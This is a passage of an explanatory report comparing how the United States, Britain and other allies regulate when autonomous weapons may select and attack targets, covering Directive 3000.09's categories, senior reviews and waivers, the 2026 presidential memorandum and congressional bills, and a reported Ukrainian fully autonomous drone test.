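# How allied militaries' rules differ on when an autonomous weapon may fire, must ask a human and must stop

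## What the rules govern and where they are written

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), covers mines, rapid-firing guns that defend ships against missiles in the last seconds of flight, systems that do the same for tanks, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears and then dive on it. These weapons do not need artificial intelligence. A sensor measures heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon fires when the reading matches a stored description of a target (the "target profile").

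Militaries have mostly aimed autonomous weapons other than mines at missiles, radars and warships, kept civilians out of the area and posted an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as armies add AI to targeting, develop swarms and invest in offensive weapons. Governments have responded with rules, which differ even among countries that expect to fight together. This comparison covers NATO members, chiefly the United States, Canada and the larger European states, along with Australia, Japan and South Korea, which each have a defence treaty with the United States.

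### The steps of an attack

An attack with any weapon follows roughly the same steps: detect an object, identify it, select it as a target, approve the attack, fire, and assess the result. Software can take over any of these steps. In current American practice, AI may help detect, identify and prioritise targets, while a person makes the final decision to attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

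An autonomous weapon, in the ICRC's sense, is one that both selects its target and fires. A drone that steers itself, or that locks on to a tank its pilot has already marked, does not meet this definition, and neither does a program that recommends targets to an officer. A drone that loses its radio link is not necessarily an autonomous weapon either. Flying without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine, and a drone that does so may still be heading for a target that a person chose before the link was lost.

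An autonomous weapon also reverses the order of detection and approval. A person approves a guided bomb strike after the target has been found, but approves the use of an autonomous weapon when it is activated, before its sensors have found anything. That person approves a kind of target within a set area and period, and cannot know which object the weapon will hit or exactly when. Much of the disagreement between allies is about how tight those limits must be to compensate for this uncertainty.

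Officials usually describe the person's place in all this with the image of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing by the research arm of the US Congress, matches each phrase to a category in US policy:

- **Human in the loop:** a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected.
- **Human on the loop:** an operator-supervised weapon, which selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can halt it.
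- **Human out of the loop:** a weapon that needs nobody after activation.

Two governments can both promise "human judgment" or "a human in the loop" and mean quite different things. The US category of "in the loop" weapons includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their own on a target that a person chose. One selection can cover a whole group of targets, so a person need not approve every shot. Weapons "out of the loop" can still involve human judgment. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that US policy calls for human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can exercise that judgment by assessing the surroundings and then deploying a weapon that operates by itself.

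The rules can be grouped by what they do. Some permit attacks and set limits on what a weapon may fire at, where and for how long. Others require a person to approve something before the weapon fires or continues firing. A third group sets out when the weapon must break off, shut down or disarm itself. A single clause can combine these functions. For example, the US directive on autonomy, as summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions, or else to terminate them or seek more input from the operator. A weapon with no radio link cannot seek that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

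### Where the rules are written

Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The rules that apply to them fall into several layers, which differ in how binding they are and how easily a government can change them.

| Layer | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that have joined it, and through them their forces | The member states together; one state alone can only leave | Yes |
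| Statute | The government and forces of one country | The legislature | Yes, with occasional secret annexes |
| Defence directive | The defence ministry and the forces under it | The minister, or the head of government | Often |
| Doctrine | Commanders and staffs, as guidance they may depart from with good reason | The military leadership; for NATO doctrine, the member nations by agreement | Mostly |
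| Rules of engagement | The units in a particular operation | The government, and commanders to whom it delegates the power | Rarely |
| Political statement | Nobody in law | The government that made it | Yes |

A lower layer may add restrictions to a higher one but may not remove any. Rules of engagement, for example, often forbid, for policy reasons, attacks that a treaty would allow. The person who fires must comply with all the layers at once. For a US user, the Congressional Research Service lists these as the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. Comparisons between allies are limited because governments usually keep secret the most specific layer, which tells a particular crew what it may do. Public texts show the most that a government might allow, and its forces may be working under narrower rules.

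How firmly a rule holds depends as much on the kind of document it is written in as on its wording. The main American text, Directive 3000.09, is a Department of Defense order rather than a law passed by Congress, so the executive can rewrite it without a vote. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a presidential memorandum issued on 5 June 2026 required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

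Members of Congress have tried to put such rules into statute. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a June bill, would legally require human judgment in autonomous weapons. A House bill followed in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), every intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. The bill would exempt missile defence. Because the quoted phrase uses "or", and oversight could mean a person who watches and can intervene, on a plain reading the bill might permit an operator-supervised weapon to attack without anyone approving the individual target.

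A directive also binds only the force that issued it, though that force may deploy the weapon in an allied country. In a letter about Directive 3000.09, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards protect civilians in host nations from American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Political statements are the easiest to make. In October 2022, a group of 70 states told the UN General Assembly that humans must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" in the use of weapons, a statement that governments could sign even if they disagreed about which of those three things matters.

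### The law of war and the weapons review

Every ally accepts three duties that underlie its national rules. They are written in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and are also part of customary law, which binds states that never joined the protocol.

Distinction means that a force may attack only combatants and military objectives. How hard this is for a machine depends on the target. Some objects, such as warships, radars and tanks, are military by nature. Others, such as a civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops, are military objectives only while they are used that way. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one triggered by the kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers drive, which could also strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. People are harder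 still to tell apart, because a sensor may detect little difference between a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender, whom the law protects, and one about to shoulder it.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. There is no formula for weighing the two. Several allies, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, assess the advantage from the attack as a whole rather than from its separate parts, and the US law of war manual takes the same approach. This gives the commander more latitude when a weapon may strike many times in one flight. The ICRC accepts this reading when the strikes belong to one finite operation, such as an attack on the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise, it wants each strike to be proportionate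 on its own.

The duty of precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. The attacker must also give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The obligation to cancel or suspend is the closest existing law comes to a general duty to stop. It does not require weapons to have a stop button, though the ICRC argues that designers should build in a way to intervene or, failing that, a way for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

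All three duties depend on someone knowing the circumstances, but with an autonomous weapon that person has to judge them before they exist. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so the user must be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This interpretation is demanding and in practice forces narrow limits on targets, area and duration. The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge on when an attack begins, and its papers do not bind governments.

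A Russian strike in July 2026 shows what can go wrong between activation and impact. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a drone that had no link to an operator. Its users had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three.

States also review weapons before using them. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and no outside body checks the result, so two allies can attach different restrictions to the same drone.

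Neither the United States nor Turkey is a party to the protocol, but the United States carries out a similar legal review under its own policy. Wood and Hamilton (2026) explain in *Winning by the Rules* that this review began in 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and that Directive 5000.01 now requires it. They distinguish it from the senior review under Directive 3000.09, in which senior officials check, before development and again before fielding, whether a weapon meets the department's policy on autonomy. Even where the practice looks the same, the legal footing differs, because Washington could drop its legal review by changing a directive, whereas a party to the protocol would have to leave the treaty.

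Both kinds of review are poorly suited to software. A review examines one version of a weapon, and the ICRC holds that a change in how the weapon selects or engages targets requires a new review. Wood and Hamilton point out that armies have good reason to retrain a model on fresh data from the front, and that testing can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next version. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development. That might save time, but it doesn't settle how large a change must be before a reviewed weapon counts as a new weapon.

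### The Ukrainian ten-drone test

A reported attack in Ukraine raises issues that nearly all of these rules cover. Ukraine is a partner of the countries compared here, not a treaty ally, so their directives do not bind it. It is, however, a party to Additional Protocol I.

On 10 June 2026 the magazine New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had once sent ten quadcopter drones to attack whatever they found in a selected area. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. The test took place in mid-2024. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an onboard AI model searched for targets. Nobody could watch or recall them. Tom's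 Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Drones with human pilots went in afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Later accounts differ on where the test took place and how many soldiers died. Some place it near Bakhmut and others near Chasiv Yar, but these are compatible because Chasiv Yar lies just west of Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports at least two deaths, and dev.ua reports several. Both figures appear to come from Kokhanovskyy's "a couple", and the evidence doesn't support a higher number than two.

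The account of the test comes from one man, a drone maker. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, notes in *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok* that nobody has published independent verification. Sari also finds it odd that an army would test a weapon without collecting data on how it performed. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. It officially maintains that it fields no weapon that selects and engages targets without human involvement, and it bars AI from the final stage of an attack. It is unclear whether that ban was in force in mid-2024, so the test, if it happened, may have broken the ban or come before it. Kokhanovskyy says that existing restrictions have kept the project from going further, and other officials at the London event said that the government was discussing looser rules with manufacturers.

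If the account is accurate, the drones were allowed to attack within a set area, could not consult a human and could not be stopped by one. That does not by itself make the attack unlawful. Sari observes that large stretches of the front are practically empty of civilians, and that operators who had made sure of this before launch would themselves have distinguished military targets from civilians. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender pose a harder problem. On Sari's analysis, the drones had to be able to recognise such soldiers and not attack them. Without that ability, using the drones would have breached the duty to verify targets, and might have amounted to fighting on the basis that there would be no survivors. This analysis would allow, at least in principle, a machine good enough to make the check. The ICRC, however, holds that humans cannot delegate these legal determinations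 to a machine, and it wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

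## What the United States allows a machine to attack

American policy sorts autonomous weapons by how much they do without a person, rather than listing what they may or may not attack. It requires senior officials to approve some of them and leaves the rest to the ordinary process for buying arms. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued the directive in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved the current public version in January 2023.

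The directive applies to the armed services, the combatant commands that run operations, and the department's agencies, but not to the CIA or any other part of the government outside the department. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, and cyber weapons. The exclusion of mines matters in comparisons with other countries because the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons.

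### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. These must be designed to let the operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. The definition does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise.

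A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Only that selection requires a person, so the weapon itself may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact.

The directive's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It expressly excludes a general class of targets and a type of target, such as one model of tank. An officer who sends a drone against a column of tanks that a scout has just reported is therefore using it as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead tells the drone to destroy any tank it finds in the valley, it is operating as an autonomous weapon.

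Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the department has not made clear how tightly bound a group must be, and infers only from the word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad. The directive is firmer, since it explicitly rules out classes and types. The article also describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition leaves open whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area, on the assumption that these belonged to the formation. A person selected the group, but it no longer exists as one, and the drones have no obvious way to tell its former members from other tanks nearby.

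The directive's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles gives a partial answer. A missile that locks on to its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the selected targets in view. Meeting this standard of likelihood depends on the crew's conduct as much as on the missile. A missile fired at a lone warship in open water meets it easily, but the same missile fired into a crowded strait on an old position report may not. The swarm would therefore remain semi-autonomous if the brigade had good reason to think that no other tanks were in the area, though the department has not published a ruling on such a case.

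The other difficult word is "intended". Many drones can do more on their own than their users allow. Just Security reports that Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to attack. On that account, the Altius is a potentially autonomous weapon that people operate as a semi-autonomous one.

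The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is hard to classify. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. STM disputes this. Under the American definition, the answer depends on who or what selected the targets, so the missing link doesn't settle it. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, the drones could adjust their course after losing their signal, but operators had picked the final targets on their screens. The public evidence doesn't establish who or what selected the convoys in Libya.

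The directive has two rules for weapons that are capable of more autonomy than their users intend. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode counts as autonomous when the department decides whether it needs senior review. And without specific approval, combatant commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt uses. This second rule means that the directive limits operations as well as purchasing. A unit that unlocked a semi-autonomous drone's dormant ability to find and attack targets on its own, and used it without approval, would break the directive even if the change took only a software update.

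### Which weapons need senior review

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon must go to senior review. The list below breaks the chart into single questions, and a "yes" to any of them exempts the weapon from the review.

1. Has an earlier senior review approved this weapon, or one that does not substantially differ from it?
2. Do its users intend it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
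3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, in order to defend a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, or an installation with people in it, against a time-critical or saturation attack?
4. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
5. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against equipment?

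If every answer is "no", the weapon goes to the reviewers. If they approve, the project continues through the normal acquisition process. If they refuse, the department may not develop or field the weapon.

Question 3 protects the use of long-established defences such as ships' anti-missile guns. A person cannot approve each shot in a time-critical attack, which leaves too little time, or in a saturation attack, which involves too many incoming weapons at once. The directive also allows for "networked" defence, in which a launcher can protect a base without being located there.

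The exemption in question 4 is worded more loosely than the one for crewed platforms. The Department of Defense does not require the attack to be time-critical or to come in large numbers, and it does not describe the defence as "local". The exemption could cover an uncrewed boat that fires by itself on approaching vessels while an operator ashore watches and can stop it. It will cover more weapons as the services buy more uncrewed boats and aircraft.

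Both defensive exemptions require the target to be "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people, but they do not require the equipment to be empty. A fighter jet with a pilot and a speedboat with a crew both count as materiel. Weapons in these categories may therefore kill people without having gone through senior review, as long as the machine selects the aircraft or boat as its target.

The last exemption is for weapons that disable things without striking them, for example by interfering with an engine or its electronics. No one has to supervise these weapons.

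The reviewers must still consider any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, goes out to attack rather than defending something, or uses physical force without an operator able to intervene. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, would need review if the United States proposed to buy it, because its purpose is attack and it looks for a type of target rather than a particular one.

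The ten drones that Ukraine reportedly launched in 2024 would fail all five questions. They searched an area for whatever they could find, nobody could watch or recall them, and they attacked soldiers. An American unit could not have avoided the review by calling the flight a test. The directive defines fielding as operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises and experiments, and it includes prototypes used operationally. An attack on enemy positions is operational use under any sensible reading. The directive would still allow the United States to use the same drones if the reviewers approved them.

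The directive makes the services and agencies responsible for submitting weapons that need approval, but a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to describe it as semi-autonomous or defensive. A working group of officials from across the department advises on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service or agency asks. The department's acquisition guidance must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, made before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not require the record to be published or checked by an outside body.

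### The two approvals

A weapon that needs senior review has to pass twice, and at each stage three officials must all approve it.

| Stage | Who must approve | Main points they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment and keeps engagements within intended limits of time and area; it accounts for risks to non-targets; plans exist for realistic testing; lawyers have completed a preliminary review |
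| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures; trained operators can understand it and switch its functions on and off; engineers can reprogram it quickly; lawyers have completed a full review |

For major programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the point in the acquisition process when the department commits to developing a design. For smaller ones, it begins after a preliminary design review. Research and early prototypes before formal development need no senior approval. Under the directive, a weapon that the department will both develop and field must pass both reviews. This implies that a drone that a company or an ally has already developed would face only the fielding review.

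A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review at both stages if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials considered. A loitering munition approved for use against ships at sea would presumably need fresh approval before a commander used it against vehicles in a town. This requirement is the closest American policy comes to a rule on what a given machine may attack. The directive does not require the department to tell the public or allied governments which targets and environments each weapon is approved for.

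It also does not define "substantially". Wood and Hamilton's concern about legal reviews, that an army may need to retrain a model faster than anyone can test it, applies here too. The Department of Defense requires reviewers to confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. But it also requires testers to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, which can delay those corrections.

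Reviewers can approve a weapon that sometimes makes mistakes. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It sets no numerical limit, so the three officials who weigh the military case for a weapon also decide how much error is acceptable.

Sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to other countries go through existing procedures for protecting technology and disclosing secrets, and the Under Secretary for Policy approves the department's position. The directive adds no separate test of how the buyer will use the weapon's autonomy, so an allied buyer has to decide that under its own rules.

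### Waivers

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The Department of Defense does not define urgent need, set a time limit on a waiver, or require a review once the emergency has passed. The directive does not require the department to announce a waiver, although Congress has imposed its own reporting duties by statute.

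The waiver covers only the paragraph that requires the three senior approvals and the section that lists what the reviewers must verify. Other parts of the directive still apply. The services must have lawyers review the weapon, it must be tested, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The department loses the point at which someone outside the programme can say no. Testing and legal review produce findings, but when the department is in a hurry, the people who want the weapon may be the ones who decide what to do about them.

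### No banned weapons, and no human in the loop

The US directive does not require a human to approve every lethal attack, though people often describe American policy that way. It does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If this required a person to approve each target, no weapon could meet both the standard and the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the senior review would have nothing to approve.

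Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban any class of weapon either. Most governments' proposals would first restrict machines that select and kill people without supervision. Under the directive, the same three officials review such a machine with the same checklist they use for one that finds and attacks radars. They may well refuse to approve it, but the directive doesn't require them to.

The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop whenever the Defense Department uses autonomous capabilities. In June 2026, however, a department official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the department uses them (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may accurately describe practice, if every weapon now in use is either semi-autonomous or has an operator who can intervene and whom the official would call "in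 the loop". But an ally that mistook the statement for the rule would expect a protection that the Pentagon has not promised.

### What is known of the review in use

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The military may have been cautious and not wanted such weapons, or the review's exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted at the time. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because missile defences and homing missiles, which made up most of the autonomy the United States then used, do not need senior approval.

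There is little evidence since then. Just Security reported in July 2026 that there had been no public reports of the United States authorising an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct statement from the department that it was not deploying any. The article says "a natural reading" of the directive is that the military does not currently authorise such weapons. But the directive only sets out how officials approve weapons, so it cannot show which ones they have approved. The absence of reports is better evidence, but it is still weak because approvals and deployments may both be secret.

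Just Security says Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, might eventually produce fully autonomous weapons. The jet skis could fall within the defensive exemptions if they protect other vessels under an operator's supervision, but not if they search for enemy boats and attack them without human approval.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised the directive for its waivers and vague terms. The text supports the complaint about wording. The directive does not define "appropriate", which determines how much a person must do, "urgent", which determines when officials may skip the review, or "substantially", which determines when an old approval runs out. People inside the department therefore decide what these terms mean.

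Defenders of the directive correctly reply that it adds a check ordinary weapons never face. The directive describes the senior approvals as "supplementary" to other requirements. An ordinary guided bomb goes through testing, legal review and the normal purchasing decisions. An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions goes through all of these and also needs approval from three senior officials, twice. On this view, a waiver leaves an autonomous weapon subject to roughly the same rules as an ordinary one.

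The reply is incomplete. The department created the extra check because it thought autonomous weapons were more likely to attack something their commander never meant to attack. If it was right, treating them like ordinary weapons removes a safeguard against that added risk. The department is also most likely to need a waiver in a war, when the pressure to field new weapons is greatest and the time for testing is shortest. The criticism would be much weaker if the department disclosed how many waivers it had granted, and for what. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether waivers are a rare exception or would become the usual route to approval in a crisis.

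Michael Horowitz, whom the Biden administration assigned to update the directive in 2022, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the present version was written to adapt to new technology, and he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the next version contains. Soldiers do have good reason to distrust a weapon that might attack the wrong target, but that reason is stronger when a mistake would hit their own side than when it would hit strangers.

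### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires an update to the directive within 90 days and a review of it every year. The memorandum covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

The memorandum does not state what the update should change. The new text must respect the chain of command and agree with the memorandum's four aims, which could support different changes. Under "adoption", agencies must speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official who disliked the senior review could call it such a barrier. Under "assurance", agencies must ensure AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective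 action as needed". If taken seriously, that definition would count against a weapon that nobody can watch or recall. "Adaptation" concerns the use of commercial technology, and "accountability" keeps commanders responsible for how their forces use AI.

Neither the memorandum nor the White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) contains the words "human judgment". The administration may still plan to keep that standard, since it accuses rival countries in the memorandum of using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight". But nothing in the memorandum stops the defence secretary from rewriting the standard.

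The context suggests a push for speed. In January, according to NOTUS, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called on the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the memorandum as part of a wider programme to speed up American AI and roll back Biden-era oversight. Senator Gallego, who had written to Hegseth about the update, told NOTUS he feared the department would change policy without thinking through the consequences. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, argued for frequent revision because a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

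Annual review creates a problem for allies that the American debate has mostly overlooked. A government that has adjusted its own rules, training or purchases to fit the directive could find a year later that American policy has changed. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. If any part of the annex concerns weapons, the public directive will be a less complete guide to American policy than it has been since 2012.

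The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December the department does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. It is not publicly known whether the update is late or exists but has not been released.

Just Security recommends that the department use the new text to settle cases like the scattered tanks. It also raises a problem that better definitions of weapons may not solve. Defence companies have begun to sell what one of them, Scale AI, calls "agentic warfare", in which AI programs gather information, draw up plans and carry out several steps of an operation. Much of the autonomy in such a system lies in the network that chooses and assigns targets rather than in the missile that strikes them. Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that proposed a hundred targets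 for an officer to approve in a few minutes might therefore never go to the reviewers, and the missiles that hit those targets would count as semi-autonomous because a person had selected each one.

### The Senate's attempt to write the rules into law

While the Pentagon was starting to revise its directive, the Senate committee that oversees the armed forces moved to stop it from changing parts of the existing text. The committee did this in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest account of the draft, which the committee finished on 10 June.

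The draft would have made the senior review a legal requirement. It would also have required the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and to design and use its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The committee took most of this from a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier, and added large parts of another bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions into the base text, so the idea had support from both parties.

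Putting the directive's phrase into a statute would stop a defence secretary from deleting it but would not make it clearer. NOTUS reports that the bill did not specify what human judgment would involve, and the department would presumably have kept interpreting the phrase much as before.

The more important change lay in the list of features that weapons would need. On the Arms Control Association's summary, systems would have to:

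- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or to end an attack;
- include a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

This goes beyond the directive, under which officials may approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. If Congress applied the list strictly, every American autonomous weapon would need to be operator-supervised, and American forces could not legally use a drone that cut all contact after launch, like those in the Ukrainian test. On a weaker reading, a system might "allow for" supervision if an operator could supervise it whenever it had a radio link, even if it carried on alone after losing the link. Armies want autonomy largely because enemies jam their radios, so the list would change little under the weaker reading.

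The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and wanted a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its bill would have barred any AI or autonomous system from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that the bill would also have forbidden the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

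For conventional weapons the committee relied on testing and record-keeping. The department would have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's independent testing office, would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. That standard comes almost word for word from the directive. The same year's Pentagon budget request would have cut the office's funding by two-thirds, so Congress would have given the office a legal duty it might lack the staff to carry out.

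In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed. The negotiators had worked from the bill that the committee formally reported on 16 June and the version that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July.

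It is not yet clear how much of the June framework survived in the negotiated bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The first two titles cover procurement and research and testing, and none of their section headings mentions the senior review, human judgment or autonomous weapons in general. They deal with narrower matters: standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels, and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. These headings suggest that Congress is keen to buy autonomous systems, but the general rules could still appear in a later title. On 8 December both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it, so the directive was still the only basis for the senior review.

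## What European allies allow and rule out

European governments tend to start by ruling out some autonomous weapons, which the American directive does not do. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have all rejected weapons that attack entirely outside human control. They have done so in policy papers, speeches, coalition agreements and diplomatic texts, none of which has the force of a statute. The category they reject is so narrow that most weapons an army might want to buy are still permitted. In practice, the allies differ mainly in what they require of the weapons they permit.

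### The British line

The UK Ministry of Defence set out the British position in an annex to its June 2022 policy statement on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry calls it "not acceptable" for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It adds that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

The statement does not define "fully autonomous". The term seems, from the rest of the annex, to mean a weapon that lacks suitable human involvement, so the ban depends on what counts as involvement. The ministry interprets this broadly, allowing a person either to supervise the weapon in real time or to control it by setting its "operational parameters" beforehand. An officer who sets the type of target, the area and the time, and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall, may therefore be sufficiently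 involved. That weapon would be autonomous under both the American directive and the ICRC's definition.

The ministry also warns that too much supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a human could react. The ministry does not limit this warning to defence. The American exemptions distinguish weapons that target people from weapons that target equipment, but the ministry does not.

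Ministers have kept to this wording when pressed for something stricter. In 2023 an MP asked James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. Forces News reported that Cartlidge answered with the 2022 wording, including the statement that Britain does not rule out AI in weapons.

The ministry leaves so much open because it thinks limits imposed on AI at the start would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compares AI to electricity. Nobody planning a large military system begins by debating whether electricity makes it unsafe, because engineers handle that risk during design, manufacture and use. The comparison works well for logistics software but less well for weapons, because AI, unlike electricity, can determine which vehicle a missile attacks.

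A panel of officials and outside experts, chaired by one of the ministry's top civil servants, advised on its ethical principles for AI but had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons. One panel member, Richard Moyes, runs Article 36, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, a response from several British campaigners, welcomed the government's acceptance that there are limits to what machines should be allowed to do, but criticised the policy's lack of detail.

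### JSP 936

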